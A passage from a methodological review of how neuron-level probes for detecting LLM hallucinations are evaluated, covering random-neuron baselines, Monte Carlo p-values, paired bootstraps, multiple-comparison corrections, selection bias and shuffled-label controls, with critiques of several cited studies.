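|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
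| Linear, selected neurons | **0.802** | **0.742** | 0.768 | **0.737** | 0.671 | **0.744** |
| Linear, final feed-forward output | 0.786 | 0.729 | **0.783** | 0.722 | 0.663 | 0.729 |
| Linear, final residual stream | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.711 | **0.682** | 0.736 |
| Neural network, selected neurons | **0.843** | 0.833 | **0.830** | **0.769** | 0.701 | **0.761** |
| Neural network, final feed-forward output | 0.815 | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.730 | 0.669 | 0.734 |
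| Neural network, final residual stream | 0.826 | **0.839** | 0.820 | 0.746 | **0.709** | 0.752 |

Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that the linear probe on selected neurons matches or beats the residual stream in five of six cases. It beats the better of the two last-layer vectors in only four, because the final feed-forward output is better for Llama on TriviaQA. The neural network also beats the better vector in four cases, but loses both Qwen comparisons. Its wins on TruthfulQA are uncertain because the leads are at most 0.023, while the scores have standard deviations of about 0.02 to 0.04 across folds.

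The type of probe matters more than the choice between selected neurons and the residual stream. For Qwen on TriviaQA, switching from the linear probe to the neural network raises the residual stream's AUROC from 0.720 to 0.839, while no gap between selected neurons and the residual stream exceeds 0.04. Much of the last layer's information may therefore be in a form that a linear probe cannot use well. Some of the increase may instead come from scaling, because only the neural networks had scaled inputs.

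This affects their most striking result, in which a linear probe on only 16 selected neurons beat one on the whole final residual stream on TriviaQA. The result shows that a very small set can hold a useful signal, but it isn't evidence that 16 neurons hold more information than the stream, because the stream's score rises considerably with a better-suited probe.

The choice of token position can also weaken the baseline. Derogar Odolou and colleagues also probed the last layer just before the model generated its final token, and every last-layer probe did worse there than at the end of the prompt. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the linear probe on the residual stream fell from 0.762 to 0.679. Comparing selected neurons read at the end of the prompt with this baseline read at the end of the answer would have shown a gain of 0.123 instead of 0.040.

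Finally, they replaced the last layer with the layer that worked best on CounterFact. They also limited the selected neurons to that layer and the layers below it, so the residual stream and the neurons came from the same part of the network. These are the neural-network scores.

| Dataset | Input to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Selected neurons, up to the best layer | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
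| TriviaQA | Residual stream at the best layer | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.818 |
| TruthfulQA | Selected neurons, up to the best layer | 0.754 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| TruthfulQA | Residual stream at the best layer | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.749 |

The residual stream beats the selected neurons for Mistral on TruthfulQA and comes within 0.003 of them for Mistral and Llama on TriviaQA. But the selected neurons match or beat the feed-forward output at its best layer in all six cases, leading it by 0.005 to 0.024 on TriviaQA.

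With the layer chosen on CounterFact, the residual-stream baseline scored the same as the last layer on TriviaQA or slightly lower. The feed-forward output gained more, especially for Qwen, where its score rose from 0.806 to 0.845. That is higher than the 0.833 of Qwen's original selected set, which could include neurons from any layer. Validation data from TriviaQA might have led to a better choice of layer for the residual stream.

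These comparisons on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA do not include random sets of the same size, so the small wins over the best layer could have the same cause as the win on CounterFact, where random neurons did at least as well as the selected ones. The earlier comparison with layer-matched random sets gives better evidence for selection at small budgets.

### The model's own confidence

Neurons that predict hallucination may only reflect uncertainty that is already visible in the model's output probabilities. Researchers can test this with a score that needs no access to neurons, such as the probability of the tokens the model generated or the entropy of its next-token distribution. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

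*Readable but Not Controllable* reports both scores. The first three numeric columns in the table come from the paper. The last column shows the better of the two confidence scores after reversing any AUROC below 0.5.

| Model | Selected neurons | Token probability | Token entropy | Better score after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.736 | 0.603 | 0.736 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.497 | 0.307 | 0.693 |
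| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.266 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.764 | 0.706 | 0.764 |

For PMC-LLaMA, the neurons lead entropy by only 0.03 in AUROC once the entropy score is reversed, compared with about 0.50 before. Entropy's original AUROC of 0.263 means that entropy was lower on the hallucinated answer in about 74% of pairs, so confidence was a fairly good predictor in the opposite direction from the one assumed. Reversing the score needs labelled data, but so does the probe. The paper treats both directions as equally useful when it ranks single neurons, so it should do the same for confidence scores.

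The reversed sign may come from pooling the datasets. PMC-LLaMA hallucinated far more often on exam questions than on PubMedQA-artificial. If it also answered exam questions more confidently, confidence would correlate with hallucination in the pooled data even if it correlated with correct answers within each dataset. Scoring each dataset separately would show whether this happened.

Another measure of confidence, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its own answer is correct. Derogar Odolou and colleagues asked twice, swapping the order of the options "True" and "False". They also recorded the lowest token logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) in each answer. The table compares both measures with the linear probe on selected neurons.

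| Score | TriviaQA: Mistral | Qwen | Llama | TruthfulQA: Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.361 |
| Lowest logit | 0.625 | 0.749 | 0.763 | 0.604 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| Selected neurons, linear probe | 0.802 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.744 |

On TriviaQA, both confidence measures slightly beat the linear probe for Qwen, and the lowest logit nearly matches it for Llama. The neural network on selected neurons performs clearly best in all three models. On TruthfulQA, confidence is much less useful. For Mistral and Llama, P(True) tends to be higher for false answers than for true ones, presumably because the models have learned as fact some of the popular misconceptions they repeat. Reversing Llama's score gives 0.639, still well below the probe's 0.744.

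Lee and colleagues found a larger gap, with an average AUROC of 0.660 for P(True) and 0.533 for perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to the model. But their models were judging supplied answers, so perplexity measured how improbable those answers were, not how confident the models were in answers of their own.

A fair comparison also requires confidence scores that are available when the probe makes its prediction. A probe at the end of the prompt predicts before the model has written anything, while the lowest logit and P(True) require the finished answer. The closest match for such a probe is the entropy of the distribution over the first answer token. To measure what the neurons add, researchers can train one classifier on the confidence scores alone and another on the scores plus the selected neurons, then compare them on the same test answers.

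## How many random draws are needed, and how should they be reported?

A draw is one random set of $k$ neurons, and its seed is the number that determines which neurons are in it. Different draws from the same network get different scores, so a study needs several to know how random neurons perform. It needs at least 19 to show, at the usual 5% level, that a selected set beats random ones. A few hundred draws are better, and usually practical because each requires only one more probe.

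### What varies between repeats

| Source of variation | What changes | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | the members of the random set | draw a new set |
| Data split | which examples train the probe and which test it | divide the data again |
| Probe initialisation | the probe's starting weights | retrain with a new probe seed |
| The language model's answers | the generated text, and so the labels and activations | generate new answers |

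Not every study has all four. Derogar Odolou and colleagues generated answers by always taking the most probable token, so each question had one fixed answer. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited a few components of Google's Gemma 4 models to stop them from repeating themselves, and sampled eight answers per prompt with eight fixed seeds. Even a fixed seed didn't always reproduce the text. When they regenerated eight looping answers from the 31-billion-parameter model in different software, two no longer looped.

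The test questions are also a sample of the questions researchers could have asked. If the same questions are used throughout, none of the four kinds of repeat can measure the uncertainty that comes from this sampling.

### Why a new probe seed is not a new draw

If a study draws one random set of neurons and trains 50 probes on it, each with a different seed, the spread of the 50 scores shows how much training varies for that set, but not how other random sets would score.

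To see how much this matters, write the score of random set $i$ with probe seed $l$ as

$$A_{il} = \mu + u_i + e_{il}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all random sets, $u_i$ is the effect of drawing these particular neurons, and $e_{il}$ is the effect of the probe seed. With $m$ sets and $L$ probe seeds for each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mL}$$

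Increasing $L$ shrinks only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_u = 0.020$ and $\sigma_e = 0.003$. The average of 50 probes on one random set has a standard error of 0.020 as an estimate of $\mu$, while the average of 50 sets with one probe each has a standard error of 0.003. The scores in the first study would have a spread of only 0.003, so its baseline would look precise even though its error would typically be several times larger.

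Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so a properly trained probe gives essentially the same score with every seed. A standard deviation of zero over 50 such runs would therefore be meaningless.

One seed can produce many draws if the program continues through its sequence of random numbers. Lazaridis and colleagues used a single seed to draw five different random sets of components for each model, and these count as five draws. Resetting the seed inside the loop is a mistake because it selects the same neurons every time. Saving the neuron indices of each draw makes this mistake easy to detect.

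### A nested procedure

The safest design uses the same data splits and probe seeds for every set, and averages each set's results over them before comparing sets. In the pseudocode below, $S$ is the selected set and $R[i]$ is random set $i$.

```
fix the pool, the budget k, the probe type and the tuning rule
for each split j = 1 to J:
    S[j] = the k neurons selected with the training data of split j
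for each draw i = 1 to m:
    R[i] = k neurons drawn from the pool with draw seed i

for each set Q among S, R[1], ..., R[m]:
    for each split j = 1 to J:
        for each probe seed l = 1 to L:
            train a new probe on Q with the training data of split j
            save the probe's score for every test example
    A(Q) = average AUROC over all splits and probe seeds

mean = average of A(R[1]), ..., A(R[m])
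sd   = standard deviation of A(R[1]), ..., A(R[m])
b    = number of draws with A(R[i]) >= A(S)
p    = (b + 1) / (m + 1)
```

For $S$, the inner loop uses $S[j]$ because the selection may differ between splits. If the language model samples its answers, another loop repeats the whole procedure with new answers, labels and activations.

The averaging step matters because five random sets with ten probe seeds each give 50 scores but only five draws. Treating the scores as 50 separate draws would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

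Running the language model usually takes the most compute. Researchers can record all the neurons' activations once and reuse the file, so each extra draw requires only training another probe.

### Spread and standard error answer different questions

The standard deviation $s$ of the $m$ random scores measures how much one random set's score typically differs from another's, which helps to show whether the selected set is unusual. The standard error of the mean score, $s/\sqrt{m}$, measures how precisely the study has estimated the average random score.

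As the number of draws grows, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while $s$ only becomes a better estimate. With enough draws, a selected set could therefore be many standard errors above the random mean even if a third of all random sets score higher.

The standard error is still the right measure of uncertainty for the gain $G$, defined earlier as the selected set's score minus the average random score. On a fixed test set, random drawing adds error to the estimate of $G$ only through that average. A study can therefore estimate $G$ very precisely even when $G$ is small compared with the ordinary differences between random sets.

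Klubička and Kelleher used the standard error in their experiments with noise. They retrained each probe 50 times, with new random noise where the test involved it, and reported the mean score with a 99% confidence interval. If two intervals overlapped, they treated the scores as indistinguishable. This suits their question, which was whether one type of vector does better than another on average. (The overlap rule is also strict, because two means can differ significantly while their 99% intervals overlap.)

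A confidence interval for the mean score of random sets would be misleading for judging a selected set of neurons. With 50 draws, a 99% interval extends only about 0.38 standard deviations to either side of the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, about 70% of individual random sets fall outside it and would therefore look "significantly different from random".

### The Monte Carlo p-value

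A direct way to judge whether the selected set is unusual is to count the random sets that do at least as well. If $b$ of $m$ draws do, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The formula holds because, if selection adds nothing, the selected set is like one more random draw. It is then equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places when all the sets are ranked by score, so the chance that at most $b$ random sets match or beat it is $(b+1)/(m+1)$.

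The more obvious formula, $b/m$, is wrong, as Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain. They were writing about genetics, where researchers often shuffle labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. The fraction $b/m$ is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a random result is at least as extreme as the observed one, but using it as a p-value ignores the error in that estimate. At a nominal level $\alpha$, the true rate of false positives is

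$$\frac{\lfloor m\alpha\rfloor + 1}{m+1}$$

where $\lfloor m\alpha\rfloor$ is $m\alpha$ rounded down. A test at the 5% level with 20 draws would actually have a false-positive rate of 9.5%. With five draws, a selected set that beats them all would get an impossible p-value of zero, although this happens by chance one time in six.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact. For neuron sets, the main condition is that the draws are all different and none is the selected set. If repeats are possible, the formula is slightly conservative. This hardly matters here, because a network with 458,752 neurons has about $2\times10^{21}$ sets of four.

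A more serious problem is that neurons are not interchangeable. Phipson and Smyth discuss a close parallel in genetics, where researchers can shuffle either genes or samples. They recommend shuffling samples when possible, because genes are usually correlated and the test assumes the shuffled items are independent.

The same problem arises with neurons, because a set can beat uniform draws just by coming from better layers. If ten of a network's 32 layers were far more informative than the rest, a method that ignored the labels and took all its neurons from one random layer could get a p-value below 0.05 almost a third of the time. A small p-value therefore shows that the selected set is unlike random draws from that pool, but not necessarily that the labels helped to find it.

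### Choosing the number of draws

The table shows what you can conclude from different numbers of draws. The last column gives the typical error in the estimated standard deviation, assuming the random scores are normally distributed.

| Draws, $m$ | Smallest possible p-value | Standard error of the mean, as a share of $s$ | Typical error in $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 45% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 32% | 24% |
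| 19 | 0.050 | 23% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 14% | 10% |
| 250 | 0.004 | 6% | 4% |

The corrected p-value is still valid with a small number of draws. As Phipson and Smyth point out, using fewer draws only reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. This loss can be large near the minimum number of draws. Suppose a selected set truly scores higher than 97% of random sets. With 19 draws, it must beat every one of them to reach $p = 0.05$, and the chance of that is 56%. With 250 draws, up to 11 random sets may match or beat it, and the chance of reaching 0.05 rises to about 92%.

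Fifty draws give a good estimate of the average and a rough estimate of the spread. Several hundred are better if the study needs a small p-value or compares many models and budgets. Small sets of neurons probably need more draws than large ones, because a single very good or very bad neuron affects their scores more.

### Where NeuroActiSep's selected set falls

Derogar Odolou and colleagues report enough detail to show where their selected set falls among random ones. This table adds the standard deviation over their 50 uniform draws to the CounterFact scores given earlier, and the lower rows are calculated from these figures.

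| | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mean, AUROC | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Standard deviation over draws | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Selected set, AUROC | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Selected set minus random mean | −0.004 | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Difference in draw standard deviations | about −2 | about −3 | about −5 |
| Range allowed by rounding | −1.2 to −3.3 | −2.5 to −3.6 | −4.0 to −6.4 |
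| Standard error of the random mean | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |

The selected set thus scores unusually low in all three models, most clearly in Llama. Its score is also about 14, 21 and 35 standard errors below the random mean, but those figures mostly reflect the number of draws. They would double with 200 draws instead of 50, although the selected set would be no more unusual.

The paper doesn't report $b$, the number of random sets that matched or beat the selected one. For a selected set two or more standard deviations below the mean, $b$ would include nearly all the random sets, so the p-value for "selection helps" would be close to 1. To test whether selection makes the probe worse, $b$ would instead count the random sets that scored as low as the selected one or lower. The smallest possible p-value is then $1/51$, or 0.039 after doubling to test for a difference in either direction.

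The study seems to have drawn new random neurons for each of its three folds, so each of the 50 scores is an average over three random sets, which reduces the spread. The selected neurons also differed between folds, but probably not by much, because any two folds shared half their training data. Using the same random set in all three folds would match the selected neurons more closely. The standard deviation of the random scores could then be up to $\sqrt{3}$ times as large, which would place the selected set about 1.2, 1.7 and 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. The result for Llama would still stand out, but the one for Mistral would be ordinary.

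The plus-or-minus figures in the paper's table are standard deviations over draws for the random sets, but appear to be standard deviations over the three folds for the selected set. Qwen's entries, 0.738 ± 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.753 ± 0.005 for random ones, overlap, but this doesn't show that the two perform equally well. The 0.012 mostly reflects how difficult each fold was, and a difficult fold lowers the scores of both kinds of set.

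The ± figures change meaning again in the main table for the other two datasets. Those for TriviaQA come from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of a single test set, while those for TruthfulQA are standard deviations over five folds. Each TruthfulQA fold contains only about 160 answers, so its score varies much more than the average of all five. A figure of ±0.033 for TruthfulQA implies an uncertainty of very roughly 0.015 in the average, so comparing the ± figures directly exaggerates how much less precise the TruthfulQA results are than the TriviaQA results.

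### Adding uncertainty from the test set

Every probe in a comparison is scored on the same test questions, so the p-value over draws applies only to those questions, and drawing more random sets does not reduce the uncertainty about results on new ones. With 800 answers, a selected set might beat all 250 random sets by 0.01, giving $p = 0.004$, but lose to most of them on 800 new answers.

A paired bootstrap over examples estimates it from the saved probe scores:

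1. Draw a new test set of the original size from the test questions, with replacement, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the AUROC of the selected set and of every random set on this new test set.
3. Subtract the average random AUROC from the selected set's AUROC.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval for the gain.

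The scores are paired because every set uses the same questions. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.005 and a correlation of 0.8 across resamples, their difference has a standard error of 0.003. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.007. Researchers can also resample the random sets in step 2 to include the uncertainty in the sets' average. The selected neurons and trained probes are still held fixed, so the interval doesn't include variation from different training data.

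*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) used a paired bootstrap to test HONES, a method for finding important neurons in models that process images and text. It compared adjusting the selected neurons with three alternatives, including adjusting a random set of neurons in the same way. Each comparison used 1,000 resamples of 500 examples, and the paper reported a two-sided p-value below 0.001 for each.

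Those p-values don't fit the other numbers in the same table. In one comparison on visual questions, the average improvement was 1.25 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.96 over resamples. If the differences were roughly normal, about one resample in ten would favour the alternative, giving a two-sided p-value near 0.19. By the same calculation, none of the 12 comparisons has a p-value as low as 0.001. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest non-zero p-value under their method is 0.002, so a value below 0.001 can only come from treating a count of zero as a p-value of zero, which Phipson and Smyth warn against.

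The test set had 3,000 images, so drawing only 500 per resample makes the standard deviation about 2.4 times too large and the test weaker than necessary. Correcting this would strengthen the evidence for the improvements, but it would not bring every p-value below 0.001. The bootstrap also doesn't account for the choice of random neurons, because it keeps each method's results fixed and resamples only the examples.

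Related examples should stay together in the bootstrap. If a test set contains several paraphrases of one fact or several sampled answers to one prompt, resampling them separately treats near-repeats as independent evidence. For example, Lazaridis and colleagues found that their edit reduced one Gemma model's share of looping answers by 16.7 percentage points. The 95% interval was 8.3 to 25.0 when they resampled individual answers, but −2.1 to 49.0 when they resampled the six prompts first and then the seeds within each prompt.

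### Correcting for several comparisons

A study that tests many models, datasets and budgets will find some low p-values by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method also controls the chance of even one false positive, and is never less powerful. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $\alpha/n$, the second with $\alpha/(n-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, only the first is significant at the 5% level under Bonferroni, while all three are under Holm.

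Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of draws a study needs. With 50 draws, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.039, which becomes 0.118 after a Bonferroni correction for the three models in the NeuroActiSep comparison. So no result from 50 draws could be significant at the 0.05 level by this method, not even Llama's result of five standard deviations. A significant result would require at least 119 draws.

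The second NeuroActiSep experiment has the same problem, even with 250 layer-matched draws. It makes 42 comparisons, across seven budgets, three models and two datasets. After correction, the smallest one-sided p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.17, and at least 839 draws would be needed to bring it down to 0.05. The consistent lead on TriviaQA is still evidence that selection helps, but the 21 wins there are not independent, because each larger selected set contains the smaller ones.

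Testing the whole curve at once requires fewer random draws than testing each budget separately. For each neuron in the selected ranking, researchers draw a random neuron from the same layer, so the first 4, 8 or 256 neurons in the random ranking match the selected ones by layer. At each budget, they subtract the random mean from each curve's value and divide by the standard deviation over draws. They then compare the selected curve's highest standardized value with those of the random curves, which gives one p-value for all seven budgets. This would leave six tests instead of 42, and 119 draws would suffice.

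The error in $b/m$ is most damaging when there are many tests. In an example by Phipson and Smyth, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have $b = 0$ and therefore a p-value of zero, which stays zero after any correction for multiple testing. A study that tested all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B in this way would find about 348 neurons with a p-value of zero by chance.

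### How studies report their draws

| Study | What it repeated | Number | What it reports | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klubička and Kelleher | probe training, with new noise where used | 50 | mean and its 99% interval | not applicable |
| Derogar Odolou and colleagues, all layers | random sets | 50 | mean and standard deviation | 0.020 |
| Derogar Odolou and colleagues, layer-matched | random sets at each budget | 250 | mean and standard deviation | 0.004 |
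| Wang, Hu and Jiang, groups shared between tasks | random sets | 10 | mean only | 0.091 |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | random sets | 5 | mean, range and count | 0.167 |

The last two studies changed or switched off components instead of training probes on them, but the same statistics apply. Wang, Hu and Jiang give no spread for their ten trials, so readers cannot tell how often a random set did nearly as much damage as the selected one. They mention "multiple seeds" for their main random baseline but not how many. They report standard deviations in another table, but over ten divisions of the data.

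Lazaridis and colleagues used the fewest random draws, five per model, but reported them most openly. They tested four models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, and for each of the eight cases they report how many random edits did at least as well as the selected one. In four cases none did, which gives $p = 0.167$ for each. They acknowledge that five draws are too few for a calibrated test. If the eight cases were independent, four or more such results would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but the two modes of each model share the same five random edits.

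A range is also hard to interpret without the number of draws, because the chance that a further random set falls outside it drops from one in three with five draws to 4% with 50. The shaded bands in the layer-matched NeuroActiSep plots cover one standard deviation on each side of the mean. If the scores are normal, about 16% of random sets lie above such a band, so a selected curve just outside it would not be unusual for a random set.

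Reporting only one draw, or only the best or worst of several, is worse still. If selection adds nothing, the selected set still beats a single random set half the time and the worst of 50 random sets 98% of the time. The best draw gets harder to beat as the number of draws grows. If scores are normally distributed, it lies on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for five draws and 2.8 for 250. The best draw can show that some random set matches the selected one, but it doesn't estimate how well random neurons usually do.

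A good report can still be short, as in this example with invented numbers: "The selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.80. The average for 250 layer-matched random sets was 0.77 (standard deviation 0.012), and three of those sets did at least as well as the selected neurons ($p = 0.016$). The gain over the random average was 0.03, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.05 from a paired bootstrap over questions."

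## When does the selection procedure itself create the gain?

If researchers select neurons using the same examples they later use for scoring, the selected neurons will look better than random ones even when no neuron carries information about the label. This selection bias arises because only the selected set was found by searching those examples, and drawing more random sets doesn't remove it.

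### Finding neurons in pure noise

Suppose all 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B produced noise, independent of the label and of each other. Researchers have $n_1 = 100$ false answers and $n_0 = 100$ true ones, and they compute every neuron's AUROC. The real value is 0.5 for each neuron, but the measured value varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{201}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.041$$

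A single neuron's AUROC would seldom fall outside 0.42 to 0.58, but the most extreme of 348,160 neurons lies on average about 4.8 standard deviations from 0.5. If the ranking ignores direction, so that 0.3 counts as 0.7, the best neuron has an AUROC of about 0.70 on the answers used to select it, but would score 0.5 on new answers.

The next table shows how the best noise neuron's AUROC depends on the number of examples and the number of neurons searched.

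| Examples per class | Standard deviation of one AUROC | Best of 10,240 neurons (one layer) | Best of 348,160 neurons (34 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Adding examples reduces the gain from selection much more than searching fewer neurons does. But the table understates the problem for sets of neurons, because small chance advantages add up. In the first row, the ten best noise neurons have an average AUROC of about 0.68. They are uncorrelated, so by the formula for combining neurons given earlier, a probe on all ten has an AUROC of about 0.9.

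Cross-validating the probe afterwards doesn't fix this. Researchers have already used the held-out answers to choose the neurons, so the neurons separate those answers too, and the cross-validated AUROC is still about 0.9. Ten random neurons would score about 0.5. The selected set would beat all of 250 random sets, giving a p-value of 0.004, even though the whole gain is noise. That p-value assumes that the selected set is like one more random draw, but researchers picked its neurons using the same labels they used for scoring.

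Real neurons are correlated, which weakens the effect, but the bias still favours the selected set.

### Choosing a layer, budget or token position

The same bias arises whenever researchers try several settings and report the one with the best test score. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.70 in each of 32 layers, and each measured value has a standard error of 0.02, which is typical for about 800 test answers. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.74 on average. Trying seven budgets and two token positions in each layer would give 448 settings, and the best would score about 0.76. In practice the settings share test answers, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. A random set tested at only one setting doesn't have this inflation.

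*Readable but Not Controllable* chooses its best layer by cross-validated AUROC, with no separate data for the choice. The bias is probably small, because each model has about 21,000 answers. The paper's 95% intervals are about 0.012 wide, which implies a standard error of 0.003, so the best of 32 equally good layers would gain about 0.006 at most by chance. That is as large as most of the selected neurons' leads over 500 random ones. But the random neurons came from the same layer, so their scores probably shared much of any inflation.

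The paper presents its narrow bootstrap intervals as evidence that a single favourable split did not drive the scores. Such intervals don't account for selection bias unless the researchers reselect the neurons in every resample. Ten noise neurons chosen from 348,160 would also keep a high score if the researchers resampled only the answers used to choose them.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues varied the neuron budget and the depth of the layers they selected from. On TriviaQA, the strongest curves peaked at 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for Qwen and Llama. They read these peaks from the evaluation scores, so the peaks describe that data but don't fairly estimate how a detector with the best budget would do on new questions. They also report that at least one combination of budget and depth beat the last-layer residual stream in all six pairings of model and dataset. This is weak evidence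 for selection, because even if every combination were only as good as the baseline, at least one would usually beat it by chance.

Reporting only the best run also creates an apparent gain. In two tables, Cavus and colleagues give AUROCs of 0.628 and 0.702 for the same model, dataset and method (Gemma 3 4B on NQ-Open). They attribute such differences to the L1 penalty selecting different neurons in different runs. Showing only the higher value would have raised the reported AUROC by 0.074 without any improvement in the method. They avoided this bias by reporting both.

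### Keeping test data out of the search

The remedy is to treat every choice that depends on labels as part of training. Nested cross-validation does this with two levels of splitting:

1. Divide the examples into outer folds. Keep related examples in the same fold, as in the bootstrap.
2. Set one outer fold aside for testing, and divide the rest into training and validation data.
3. For each candidate layer, budget, token position and penalty, rank the neurons and fit the probe on the training data alone. Score the result on the validation data.
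4. Keep the setting with the best validation score. Rank the neurons and fit the probe again with the training and validation data together, then score the test fold once.
5. Repeat with each outer fold as the test fold, and average the scores.

Random sets go through the same steps, except that the neurons are drawn at random instead of by ranking. The neurons and settings may differ between folds, so the average measures how well the procedure works rather than any one set of neurons.

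A single split into training, validation and test data is enough when examples are plentiful. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), which looks for neurons that predict incorrect tool calls, grouped its splits by prompt and fixed them before fitting anything. Its main results come from one split, evaluated once.

Experiments that change a model's activity need the same separation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of attention heads that copy names, used one set of prompts to select the heads, another to compute the values that would replace their activity, and a third to measure the effect. This was meant to keep the final test from benefiting from names or sentence templates used in the earlier steps.

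### Did the hallucination studies rank neurons inside the folds?

For their CounterFact scores, Derogar Odolou and colleagues ranked neurons on two folds and tested the selected ones on the third, rotating through all three folds. They then merged the three rankings into one set by counting the number of folds in which each neuron was selected and breaking ties by its average score. Testing this merged set on CounterFact would have been a leak, because each example had helped to produce two of the three rankings. They tested it only on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, whose labels played no part in the ranking. Noise in the CounterFact ranking therefore cannot explain why their selected neurons beat layer-matched random ones on TriviaQA.

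It is unclear whether the selection procedure created the gain in *Readable but Not Controllable*. The paper describes five-fold cross-validation for the probe but doesn't state whether the ranking took place inside the folds. It mentions a held-out test set only for its steering experiments, which changed the model's activity to try to reduce hallucination.

Ranking neurons on the same answers used for cross-validation can inflate a probe's score, even with 21,000 answers. If BioMistral's best layer contained 14,336 independent noise neurons, ranked on all the answers, a rough calculation gives each of the top 500 an AUROC of only about 0.51, but a probe on all 500 would score roughly 0.67 in cross-validation. Real neurons overlap far more, so the effect in the actual study would be much smaller. A leak could still account for the selected sets' tiny lead over 500 random neurons. It would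 not threaten the paper's conclusion that random neurons catch up, because it would have helped the selected neurons.

Transfer to a new dataset is useful evidence when a paper leaves out details of its selection procedure. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA and tested it on BioASQ without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.868. Chance patterns in the TriviaQA labels would not carry over to biomedical questions. Similarly, in the original H-Neurons study, Mistral's selected neurons kept most of their lead over random ones on NQ-Open after training only on TriviaQA. These results rule out noise as the main explanation, but the selected neurons could still be ahead because they are in better layers or have higher variance.

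### Running the whole procedure on shuffled labels

Researchers can test their code for selection bias by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, including the ranking, the choice of settings and the scoring. Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the activations, so a sound procedure should score about 0.5 on average. The procedure in the noise example above would score about 0.9, which would reveal the leak.

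Random neurons are chosen without a search, so their score doesn't show how much a search can inflate the result. A shuffled run, however, cannot show whether the selected neurons are better than ordinary ones. The table uses illustrative AUROCs to show how the two controls work together.

| Situation | Selected set | Random sets | Whole procedure on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only noise, ranked on all examples | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
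| Only noise, ranked inside the folds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Signal in most neurons, ranked inside the folds | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Signal in few neurons, ranked inside the folds | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The selected set clearly beats the random sets in both the first and last rows, but only the shuffled run shows which gain is real.

If runs with shuffled labels score well above 0.5, researchers should fix the leak rather than subtract the excess from the real-label score. The inflation may be smaller under the real labels than under shuffled ones, because neurons with a real signal take places in the selected set that noise would otherwise fill.

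The errors a shuffled-label control can detect depend on which labels are shuffled. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes a model's hidden states, shuffles the training labels in each fold and keeps the real test labels. This tests whether the probe's performance depends on the match between labels and activations or could come from class balance and fitting alone. But it can miss a leak in neuron selection. If researchers rank the neurons once using all the real labels and then shuffle only the probe's training labels, the probe learns nothing useful and scores about 0.5, however biased the ranking was. Shuffling only the test labels, as *PARALLAX* did, misses the leak for a similar reason.

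*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* uses both shuffled labels and layer-matched random neurons as controls. After each shuffle, it recalculates the direction for pushing the model's activity but doesn't mention selecting the neurons again, so this control tests the direction and not the neuron selection. It used 20 shuffles in most cases and three where compute was limited. The smallest possible p-values, by the same formula as for random draws, are 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.25 with three.

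Shuffles should preserve any structure that isn't under test. If several examples share a label because they come from the same prompt, researchers should move their labels as a block. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, trained small networks on sequences in which every position has a label, and shuffled whole label sequences instead of individual labels.

### Control tasks and selectivity

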